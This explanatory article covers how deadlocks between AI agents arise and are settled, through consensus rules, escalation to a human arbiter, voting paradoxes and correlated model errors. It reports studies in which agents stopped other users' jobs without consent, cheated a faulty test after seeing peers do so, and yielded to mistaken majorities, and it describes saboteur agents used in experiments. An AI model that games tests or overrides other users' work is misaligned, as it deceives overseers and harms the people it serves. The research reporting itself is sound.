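# How people decide when AI agents cannot agree

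## What a deadlock between AI agents is

Companies now give many jobs to several AI systems, which divide the work or check one another's results. Sometimes the systems have to agree before anything happens, and they do not. For example, two AI systems in a buyer's accounts department might check a supplier's €40,000 invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's file. Everything matches except the bank account, which is new, and the file contains a letter announcing the change. One system accepts the letter and answers "pay", but the other finds no proof that the supplier sent it and answers "hold". The department lets the software act only when the answers match, by releasing the money if both are "pay" or sending the invoice back if both are "hold". Because the answers differ, the software does neither.

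Each of the two systems is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older definition of an agent as software that observes an environment, deliberates about a goal and acts on the environment. In current agents, a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, deliberates, and the agent observes and acts by calling outside tools. Two agents working on one invoice form a *multi-agent system*, which is a group of agents whose outputs or actions depend on one another, even if they don't talk to each other. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that interfere with one another's work, models such a system as agents with private states inside one shared environment, which includes everything that another agent can change.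 The supplier's file and each agent's mailbox belong to that environment, while the reasoning that led one agent to "hold" is part of its private state.

The department's rule sets the *consensus*, the level of agreement that the system requires before it acts. The same answers can meet one rule but not another. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three agents work on a mathematical problem and answer 17, 17 and 13. A system that requires a majority can act on 17, but one that requires unanimity can't act yet. With two agents, both rules require the same thing, because a one-to-one split has no majority. Adding a third agent would produce a majority in every split between "pay" and "hold", though the majority might sometimes be wrong.

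Someone also has to define when two answers are the same. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another LLM to judge this. It is instructed to accept abbreviations and paraphrases as agreement, and to reject answers that differ in a date or a number or that overlap only in part. By that standard, "pay" does not match "pay once the supplier confirms the account". A looser judge might accept the two as a match, and €40,000 would be paid without anyone checking that the supplier had confirmed the account. Agents can also agree on an incorrect answer, which is called a *wrong consensus*. If a fraudster wrote the letter and both agents accepted it, their answers would match and the payment would go through with no sign of a problem at the time.

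A *deadlock* is a state in which the agents have not met the rule for agreement and will not meet it by following their own procedure. A split after one round may still be resolved, because agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, as *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* reports. If the department allows five rounds of discussion, the agents are in deadlock when they are still split between "pay" and "hold" after the fifth. Many systems use a fixed limit like this, which can cut off reasoning that a hard case needs. A sixth round might have settled the invoice, so whether the agents are in deadlock depends partly on the limit an engineer chose.

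Without a limit, agents can fall into a *livelock*, in which they keep working and replying indefinitely but make no progress towards a decision. Lyu and colleagues give a minimal example. One agent must set x to half of y, another must set y to half of x, and the software tells each agent whenever the other changes a number. Both numbers start at 8. The first agent writes x = 4. The second learns of the change and writes y = 2, so the first must write x = 1, and so on without end. If the agents had gone one after the other, each would have halved once and stopped. Lyu and colleagues propose ranking the agents before the start and sending notifications of changes only from lower-ranked agents to higher-ranked ones.

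Livelocks also occur in conversation. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes a sales agent whose counterpart will proceed only if the agent does something its rules forbid, such as signing a non-disclosure agreement. The agent politely declines, the counterpart asks again, and the negotiation makes no progress. The paper calls this a "compliance deadlock", which shows how loosely people use these words. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) separates them more strictly. Robots in a deadlock cannot move, while robots in a livelock keep moving but get nowhere. Agents that exchange text can be in both conditions at once under the definitions used here. The two invoice agents may fall silent after the fifth round, or they may keep restating the same two paragraphs, which is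 harder to spot because the logs still show activity. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that timeouts and stalls made up most of the failures when LLM agents had to settle on a single number.

### Waiting in a circle

In computing, the word "deadlock" is much older and usually describes a different situation, in which each member of a group waits for another to act first, so none of them acts. The textbook case is the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to an exam exercise Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no fork is free, so nobody can eat, and nobody lets go.

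Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put LLM agents at that table in *DPBench*. When all five acted simultaneously and could not communicate, agents running GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. With the same Gemini model, the rate fell to zero when agents exchanged three rounds of messages before anyone reached for a fork, or when a paragraph in the prompt fixed which fork to pick up first. A single round of messages made almost no difference. These figures are rough because each rests on 20 or 30 episodes, and the deadlock count includes episodes that ran out of time. Locks on shared files and servers also cause deadlocks. Lyu and colleagues tested a standard scheme in which each agent reserves whatever it reads or writes until it has finished. It produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because agents hold their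 reservations through minutes of reasoning.

None of these agents disagreed about anything. The invoice agents could get stuck in the same way if one waited to answer until the other had checked the bank account, and the other waited to check the account until the first had confirmed the amount. Asking a finance manager to choose between "pay" and "hold" would be pointless, because neither agent would have given an answer. The department would need an engineer to put the steps in a workable order.

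Engineers can rule out circular waiting completely and still end up with agents that disagree. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for specifying who sends what to whom. A message sequence chart is a diagram with one line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The designer writes one plan for the whole system, and software derives a separate program for each agent from it. A single agent decides each branch or loop in the plan and sends its choice to all the other agents that take part in what follows, so no agent is left waiting for a message that belongs to the branch not taken.

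The researchers prove that in programs derived in this way, the agents always have some way to finish, however far they have got. Formally, for every partial run M there is a complete run M′ with M ⪯ M′, meaning that each agent's steps in M are the beginning of its steps in M′. Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, has confirmed the result.

The worked example is medical. Two LLMs read a patient's notes and decide whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. Each first makes an *independent judgment*, which is a judgment formed before seeing what the others concluded. One of the two then compares the verdicts. If they differ, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and compare again, until they agree or reach the limit on rounds. A function then returns the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if there is none.

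The proof covers this workflow whatever the models answer, because it relies on each call to a model returning a value but not on what that value is. It doesn't cover calls that never return. If the models still disagree after the last round, the function returns "unknown" and the run is complete. This outcome satisfies the theorem, even though the patient has no diagnosis. The accounts department could check invoices with nearly the same workflow, and would sometimes get "unknown" as the answer to whether it should pay €40,000.

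### Asking a person

Some systems pick an answer by an *automatic tie-break*, a rule that involves no person, such as a majority vote, a ranking of agents or a random draw. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a statistical test after each round determines whether the debate continues. If the test ends in "no consensus", the software takes the most confident agent's answer. This happened on only 1.5% of school mathematics problems, because the three models nearly always agreed in the first round, but those problems are more clear-cut than a question about an invoice with a doubtful letter in the file.

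*Escalation* means passing a decision from the agents to a person, the *arbiter*, when the agents cannot make it themselves. For the invoice, the arbiter might be a finance manager, who can telephone the supplier. The diagnosis workflow does not escalate, because the user receives only the word "unknown", without either model's verdict or reasons, and the message contains no request. The language that Bollig and colleagues designed does allow escalation. A designer can write a human action into the plan, and the software stores it as a task that persists through restarts until somebody completes it. A manager on holiday may not respond for two weeks, so an escalation needs a *default action*, which is what the system does if no person answers in time.

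Agents occasionally escalate a deadlock to a human without being told to. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes experiments in which three agents with contradictory instructions for one codebase kept undoing one another's work. In some runs the conflict never ended, while in others the agents agreed on a truce and asked for a human.

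Escalation at a deadlock differs from a request for permission, though the two are easily confused. A request for permission contains one proposal, which the person accepts or refuses, and it can come from a single agent that disagrees with nobody. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Since August 2026 an automatic classifier has checked each step instead on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Singapore's official framework for agents also deals with permission when it tells organisations to define the checkpoints that need human approval, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The arbiter of the invoice,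 by contrast, receives two incompatible answers with reasons for each, and cannot settle the matter with a plain "yes".

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also blurs the distinction, listing approval gates and escalation criteria separately but then combining them in one formula. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. Disagreement between agents is not one of the conditions, and a payment of €40,000 would probably meet the last two even if both agents favoured it.

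Stepping in unasked is also different from settling a deadlock, because a person watching the agents can do it even when they agree. The finance manager might read the log, notice the new account and block the payment, even though both agents had answered "pay". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions between people and agents. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of Claude Code let more steps through without checking them but also interrupted more often, and the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These findings are about people supervising a single agent, so they don't show how often several agents deadlock or what people do when that happens.

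### Where an escalation can go wrong

If the department wants a person to settle its deadlocks, it first needs a way to detect them. That is simple if the software counts rounds, but much harder if the agents keep rewording their positions, or if one of them adds a condition to its "pay" and the comparison still treats the two answers as a match.

The next choice is whether to ask a person, and whom. A manager who is asked about every disagreement over a €12 parcel may stop reading the requests, but a department that never escalates gets little from its second agent. The department can also ask the wrong person. The clerk on duty may have the authority to release the money but know nothing about the supplier, while the buyer who has dealt with that supplier for ten years may not be on the list of people to ask.

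The person who decides will see what the system shows them, which is called the *decision brief*. Two briefs on the same invoice can leave that person with different questions to answer. One might show that the first agent is 94% confident in paying and the second is 61% confident in holding. Another might show that the supplier's bank account changed last week and that nobody has confirmed the change by telephone.

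The manager may also decide badly, by siding with the agent that writes more fluently or by guessing when a two-minute call would have given the answer. Even a good decision can come too late. For example, the payment run goes out at noon, but the request sits in an inbox until two o'clock, when the manager answers "hold". Lyu and colleagues put payments among the few operations that no software can reverse. Sending a payment by mistake is therefore worse than holding one by mistake, because the department can release a held payment the next day but may never recover one it has sent.

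Finally, somebody has to record what the manager decided, on what information and for what reason. Without that record, the department cannot check later which agent was right about the letter, and the agents may well disagree again when the supplier's next invoice arrives with the same new account number.

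## Why AI agents fail to agree

Any of five causes could lead one invoice agent to choose "pay" and the other "hold", and a remedy for one cause often does not fix the others.

AI agents may disagree because they have different facts. If one agent reads last week's supplier database and the other reads a copy from March, each answers correctly for the records it has. Comparing the records will expose the contradiction, but somebody still has to find out which one is right. Computer scientists call the general problem belief merging, which means combining sets of statements that may contradict one another into one consistent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of four medical experts, three of whom consider a vaccine effective in people over 65 while the fourth does not. A majority vote would favor the three, which would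 be a mistake if the fourth were much more trustworthy, and the opinions alone don't show whether that is so.

The agents may instead have the same facts but too few to settle the question. Neither knows whether the supplier really sent the letter, so one assumes it did and the other doesn't. More discussion won't tell them who wrote it, but a phone call to the supplier would.

Agents can also disagree because an instruction is unclear. Suppose the department told both agents to pay invoices that "match the supplier's file". The file contains both the old account number and the letter announcing the new one, so either answer is a reasonable reading of the instruction. Whoever wrote the instruction can clarify what it means, which also settles the question for later invoices.

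Sometimes the agents have conflicting goals, because they serve different users or have different roles. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, four agents tutor one student. They separately handle step-by-step support, misconceptions, motivation and the student's awareness of how they learn. All four may propose reasonable replies, but the student can receive only one. The conflict was worse in Anthropic's experiments, where agents undid one another's work. Each had been told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Someone with authority over all the goals has to rank them or separate the work.

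Finally, the procedure may be faulty. The agents might have no disagreement, or one they could easily settle, but follow steps that don't lead to a decision. The dining philosophers had this problem, and an engineer could end their deadlock by setting the order in which they picked up forks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that letting the agents remember earlier rounds had no detectable effect.

### Failing to agree on a number

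*Can AI Agents Agree?*, by Berdoz and colleagues, isolates the procedure for reaching agreement from conflicts over the outcome. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no stake in which number the group chooses. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification, sees what the others proposed, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all its honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. A simple convention, such as adopting the lowest starting number, would be enough.

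The agents played the game 600 times without any saboteurs, in groups of 4, 8 and 16, and succeeded in only 41.6% of the runs. They used two small open-weight models. The larger one, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. A warning in the prompt that saboteurs might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

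Most failures were stalls and timeouts, probably because of the rules of the game. Under the prompt, agents should vote to stop only once the group agrees, so a divided group usually continues until the rounds run out. The agents also revise simultaneously in response to the previous round, so two agents at 10 and 30 can swap numbers and still disagree. No agent is responsible for choosing the final number. Honest agents also have no reason to move towards a number that none of them started with.

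When the researchers added even one saboteur to a group of eight honest agents, the success rate collapsed, again mostly through timeouts. These timeouts are limited evidence that such groups resist manipulation, because the saboteurs were told to prevent agreement and a timeout counted as a win for them. A saboteur trying to make the group choose a particular number, such as 40, might have had more success in steering it.

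*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) compared the results of a similar game with a classical theorem. The theorem says that if N agents can all communicate and B of them are saboteurs, an algorithm that always brings the honest agents to agreement exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. The experiment had 15 honest agents, so N = 15 + B, and the condition holds for up to seven saboteurs (22 = 3 × 7 + 1). With six saboteurs, which is within this limit, agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, didn't agree in any of ten runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This is consistent with the theorem because the agents were improvising from a prompt rather than following such an algorithm.

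Agreement rose to about 100% when software applied part of a classical algorithm. Before each agent chose its next number, the software removed the B lowest and B highest proposals from what it saw. For example, if there is one saboteur and the proposals are 2, 19, 21, 24 and 49, the agent sees only 19, 21 and 24. In one test the software removed six proposals from each end although the group contained no saboteurs. Agreement still rose from 60% to 100% over ten runs, so the agents' own way of converging was part of the problem.

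The filter removes numbers at the ends of the range, which is where the saboteurs in this experiment pushed. A subtler saboteur could evade it by proposing numbers in the middle. The filter also works only on answers that lie on a scale, so it can't settle a choice between "pay" and "hold", which have no highest or lowest.

### Unstable majorities and the choice of rule

When agents do change their answers, it can be unclear when the system should act. In the mathematics problem from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 after one round. The first agent then reads the others' reasoning, finds its own arithmetic mistake and switches to 13. A majority rule outputs 17 if it is applied after the first round and 13, the correct answer, if it is applied after the second. The majority can keep changing in later rounds. Two agents could even end up in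 a livelock, where they swap answers every round, each persuaded by the answer the other has just given up, and never agree.

The remedy in that paper is to wait until enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds. If the rule requires two agents to agree for two rounds, and the majority moves from 17 in the first round to 13 in the second, the count restarts at one. The system then outputs 13 if the majority holds in the third round. This filters out brief majorities, but the system will still output a wrong answer if enough agents agree on it for two rounds.

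The same paper measured how readily agents change their answers. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 answers out of 100 after reading the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer. The paper takes this as a sign that strong models filter out inferior reasoning. But only 62% of DeepSeek-R1's original answers were correct, so it also kept nearly all of its wrong ones. Two agents that change their answers this rarely would still disagree however many rounds they had.

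*Debate or Vote* gives a more general reason to doubt that longer debate will help. Across seven benchmarks, a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate. The paper models each agent's belief during a debate as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. If an agent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 before a round, the expected probability afterwards is still 0.6. A particular round may raise or lower that probability, but on average the agent moves no closer to the truth. Llama's improvement seems to contradict this, but Llama was reading the work of a much stronger model and so received something it lacked.

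The rule for ending a debate also matters. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Some rules used a vote, and others required the agents to agree on an answer, unanimously in the strictest case. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, while the consensus rules did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. More rounds of discussion before a vote made the results worse.

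One of the voting rules, approval voting, often caused deadlock. It lets each agent mark every answer it finds acceptable, and it produced no decision in 59% of cases. When agents each approve several answers, two often tie. The experiments used Llama 3 models, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Agents with different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each agent worked for a different user with a single agent that served all the users. They used four simulated settings in which users shared something scarce. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, could handle every request, so that differences would reflect coordination. The agents did not have to agree before acting, so teams often failed without a formal deadlock, either because too few agents acted or because one acted against another's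 user.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message one another.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One agent for all | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Developers' queue for merging code | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | A stated priority order and an early decision to drop the last item (97%) |
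| Clinic calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled successfully | 84.3% | Explicit booking instructions (95.3%) |
| Group order or booking | One user's special request kept about half as often | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

Stalling was worst with the computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces) from a budget of 100 million, and nobody had told the agents whose jobs had priority. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, helped at every team size, even when the lead could only advise. A lead instructed to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the single agent's score.

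Other agents took what they needed. Those running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher. A group's total score can therefore rise while a user loses something they never agreed to give up, and this loss can't be detected from the score alone.

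In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Between 65% and 77% of team runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that violated the request. Much of this was a procedural problem rather than a conflict of goals. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% kept the request, compared with 45.5% of plain reruns. When only a lead agent could check out, 47.4% kept it, little better than a plain rerun.

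In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients needed same-day appointments in a full calendar. In half the scenarios, the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, and teams did worse in these for most of the models. But missing information did not explain most of the Opus 5 teams' failures there, since some agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients they failed. The agents often booked a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better than the single agent when given instructions that ruled out any alternative to a same-day visit and told agents to act on what they heard from other callers. Opus 5 agents also did better without a private message channel (81.0%) than with one (69.5%), because they could still read shared patient notes.

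Adding a lead agent solved the computing budget problem but hardly helped with the group order, so knowing that a team has failed is little help in deciding what to change. *Worse Together* didn't test a human arbiter, but its fixes suggest that a person can often help more by stating priorities beforehand than by settling each dispute afterwards.

### When everyone knows everything

Some disagreements would remain even if every agent had all the facts, clear instructions and a sound procedure. Suppose the finance manager calls the supplier, who confirms the new account and offers 2% off whatever the company pays today. The company can pay everything today for €39,200, pay half today and half in 60 days for €39,600, or pay everything in 60 days for €40,000. Three agents with different roles rank the options.

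| Agent's role | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep costs down | All today | Half and half | All in 60 days |
| Protect cash without straining the supplier's patience | Half and half | All in 60 days | All today |
| Keep the books simple and leave time for checks | All in 60 days | All today | Half and half |

Two of the three agents prefer paying everything today to paying in halves, two prefer halves to paying everything in 60 days, and two prefer paying in 60 days to paying today. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, although each agent's own ranking is consistent. The philosopher Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, traces this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, to an essay the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain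 how three consistent raters can produce an inconsistent ranking of AI agents.

If the department held two votes in sequence, the order of voting would decide the result. If the agents first choose between "today" and "halves", "today" wins and then loses to "60 days". If they start with "halves" against "60 days", the final winner is "today". With two points for a first choice and one for a second, all three options score three. Any other scale of points would also produce a tie, because each option has exactly one first, one second and one third place. Only a random draw or a rule that favours one agent or one option can pick a winner here. Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions at once, as List explains.

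How often cycles occur depends on how much the agents' rankings vary. If three agents ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) would form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three voters and random preferences, the probability of a cycle among n options is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. A cycle among minor options is harmless if one option still beats all the others. Agents built on similar models will rarely rank at random, but agents with deliberately different roles are more likely to produce a cycle.

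The discursive dilemma concerns reasons instead of rankings. Suppose the department pays only if the delivery counts as complete and the invoice as correctly addressed. Two of 400 chairs arrived scratched, and the invoice bears the company's former name. All three agents know these facts but judge them differently.

| | Delivery complete? | Invoice correctly addressed? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
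| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the department's rule correctly. A majority accepts each condition for payment, but a majority also votes against paying, so software that requires the answer to follow from the agreed reasons cannot act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original version of this problem, in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The court can vote on the premises and derive the verdict from them, or vote directly on the verdict. For the invoice, the first procedure gives "pay" and the second gives "hold".

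*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) treats such cases as one problem. Every voter respects a constraint that links several questions, but when the majority decides each question separately, the combined answers violate it. In the first example the constraint is that preferences must not run in a circle, and in the second it is the department's rule for payment.

Debate can break either deadlock if it changes an agent's mind. But no agent here has made a mistake for the others to find, so there is no reason to expect a change, or to trust the outcome more if one occurs. The manager can judge what matters to the company. The rankings show that one agent prefers paying today and another prefers paying later, but not that the discount is worth €800 while a second bookkeeping entry takes ten minutes. Agents could make that comparison too if somebody had told them what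 the supplier's patience is worth. For the chairs, the manager can decide whether two scratches in 400 chairs make a delivery incomplete, or choose which of the two voting procedures the department will use. It is best to choose the procedure before anyone knows the votes, because choosing it afterwards amounts to choosing the result.

The case for asking the manager has to rest on something the agents lack, such as the authority to decide which of the company's goals gives way. One person may be less likely than a committee to give contradictory answers. A theorem shows that, when questions are linked as they are for the chairs, only a dictatorship, in which one member's judgments always prevail, satisfies four modest conditions on combining judgments. But making one of the three agents the permanent dictator would be just as consistent as asking the manager, and quicker.

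## What disagreement reveals and what agreement hides

Asking the manager helps only if the manager is more likely to be right than the agents' votes are. To make this comparison, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is right after the vote. It multiplies the odds before the vote by how many times more likely those votes are if the answer is right than if it is wrong.

Suppose each of the two invoice agents gives the right answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. One answers "pay" and the other "hold". If "pay" is right, the probability of those votes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If "hold" is right, it is 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16. The split therefore leaves the odds unchanged, as it would for any accuracy the two agents share, and the decision depends on what the manager already knows. A manager who knows that 19 of the last 20 such letters were genuine should still put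 the odds that this one is genuine at 19 to 1.

When two agents disagree about an invoice, one of them has made a mistake. Two agents that are each right 80% of the time, and that err independently, agree on 68% of invoices and are right on 94% of those (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If one agent is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the better agent is right almost four times as often as the other when they disagree.

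The reasons agents give for their votes can also shift the odds. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models a judge who adds up evidence in log odds. Each agent's message m adds log[p(m | yes) ÷ p(m | no)], which compares how likely that message is under each answer. A fluent paragraph adds nothing if an agent would be equally likely to write it about a genuine letter or a forged one. A record of a phone call to the supplier could add a great deal.

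With a third agent of the same accuracy, a split now favours the majority's answer. If two agents answer "pay" and one answers "hold", the votes have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if "pay" is right and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if "hold" is right, a ratio of four to one for "pay". Suppose a manager who is right 70% of the time, independently of the agents, looks at the invoice and favours "hold". This judgment counts seven to three against paying, but the odds are still 12 to 7 for "pay", so the manager should not overturn the vote without better evidence.

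Under a unanimity rule, the manager decides whenever the agents disagree. Three such agents would split on 48% of invoices. The majority is right on 80% of those and the manager on 70%, so escalating them all lowers accuracy over all invoices from 89.6% with a majority vote to 84.8%. Escalation would improve accuracy only if the manager were right on more than 80% of the splits.

The department can't choose a rule from average accuracies alone, because the rule applies to split cases, which tend to be harder than average. Suppose each agent is right on 99% of easy invoices and 61% of hard ones, and half the invoices are hard. Average accuracy is still 80%, but nearly all the splits come from the hard half, and the odds that the majority is right drop from 4:1 to about 5:3. A manager who is right on 70% of the split invoices would do better than the vote.

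### Why errors coincide

The four-to-one odds also depend on the agents making mistakes independently. If two of the three run on the same model and always answer alike, their votes count as one, and a two-to-one split gives the same even odds as a one-to-one split. Agents on different models may also make the same mistakes, because developers train those models on much of the same text.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works for any two kinds of error. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is

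p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two invoice agents each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 4% of invoices. With a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4%. The agents also disagree on fewer invoices, 19% instead of 32%, and the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from 6% to 13%. The department might take the drop in disagreements for an improvement, although neither agent has become more accurate. Even if a manager settled every disagreement correctly, 10.4% of invoices would still be wrong.

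Measured correlations are often at least this high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three models that answer questions about images, at rates of 64–74% against 26–27% by chance. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of three developers' models at 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

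Adding more agents therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, a panel is worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli found that hard questions, which can mislead many judges at once, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of the datasets. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges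 on the same kinds of question and still found only about two independent votes by this measure.

Models also fail together in mathematics, where answers are clearer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That rate, 5.2%, is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though 17 problems are too few to estimate it precisely. Voting could not have produced a correct answer to any of the 17, because no model gave one.

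A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. Lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, and a less accurate partner can cancel that gain by raising the first. Disagreement exposed about 40% of the better classifier's mistakes.

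Still, that is 40% more than a single agent would expose, and some pairs do better. Chen, Niu and colleagues had models look for errors in another model's answers. Someone who always knew which of two models to believe would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone, depending on the task and the pair.

Agents can also share an error because of what the system gives them to read. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models read the same passages from 15,600 annual reports of American companies and record whether each report disclosed a numerical limit set by a lender, such as a maximum leverage ratio of 4 to 1. Some companies state the limit only in an attached loan agreement. When Gun included these attachments, each model flagged about three more reports per hundred, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 percentage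 points.

Gun explains this by splitting each answer into the truth, an error common to all the models, and an error specific to one. Comparing two answers cancels out the truth and the common error, so agreement measures only the specific errors. To find the common ones, Gun had other LLMs read a sample of complete reports. Of 220 reports in which all four models had found no limit, 16 contained one, or about 5% of such reports after weighting. All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages the software selected. The true figure may be higher, because the checking LLMs could also have missed some limits. Similarly, two invoice agents that read the same file containing a forged letter could share an error that comparing their answers would not reveal.

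### Agreement that nobody has checked

Agents whose errors would otherwise be independent can still end up agreeing if they see one another's answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues had one agent read the answers and reasons of five others before giving its own. Most models stayed accurate when one or two of the five argued for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did. When all five did, an agent running Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also reduced accuracy more. The researchers had instructed agents to argue for wrong answers, so the experiment shows how agents yield to a mistaken majority but not how often one forms. Most of the models tested were also small or are now old.

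An incentive to agree can hide disagreement among agents even when none of them is a saboteur. When Chen, Niu and colleagues told debaters to seek consensus, stronger agents gave up correct judgments to agree with weaker agents, and debaters repeated each other's arguments almost word for word. Recording each agent's independent judgment before the debate at least preserves evidence of any initial disagreement.

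Agents copy each other's behaviour as well as each other's answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to submit honest code or report the problem. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw one of them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

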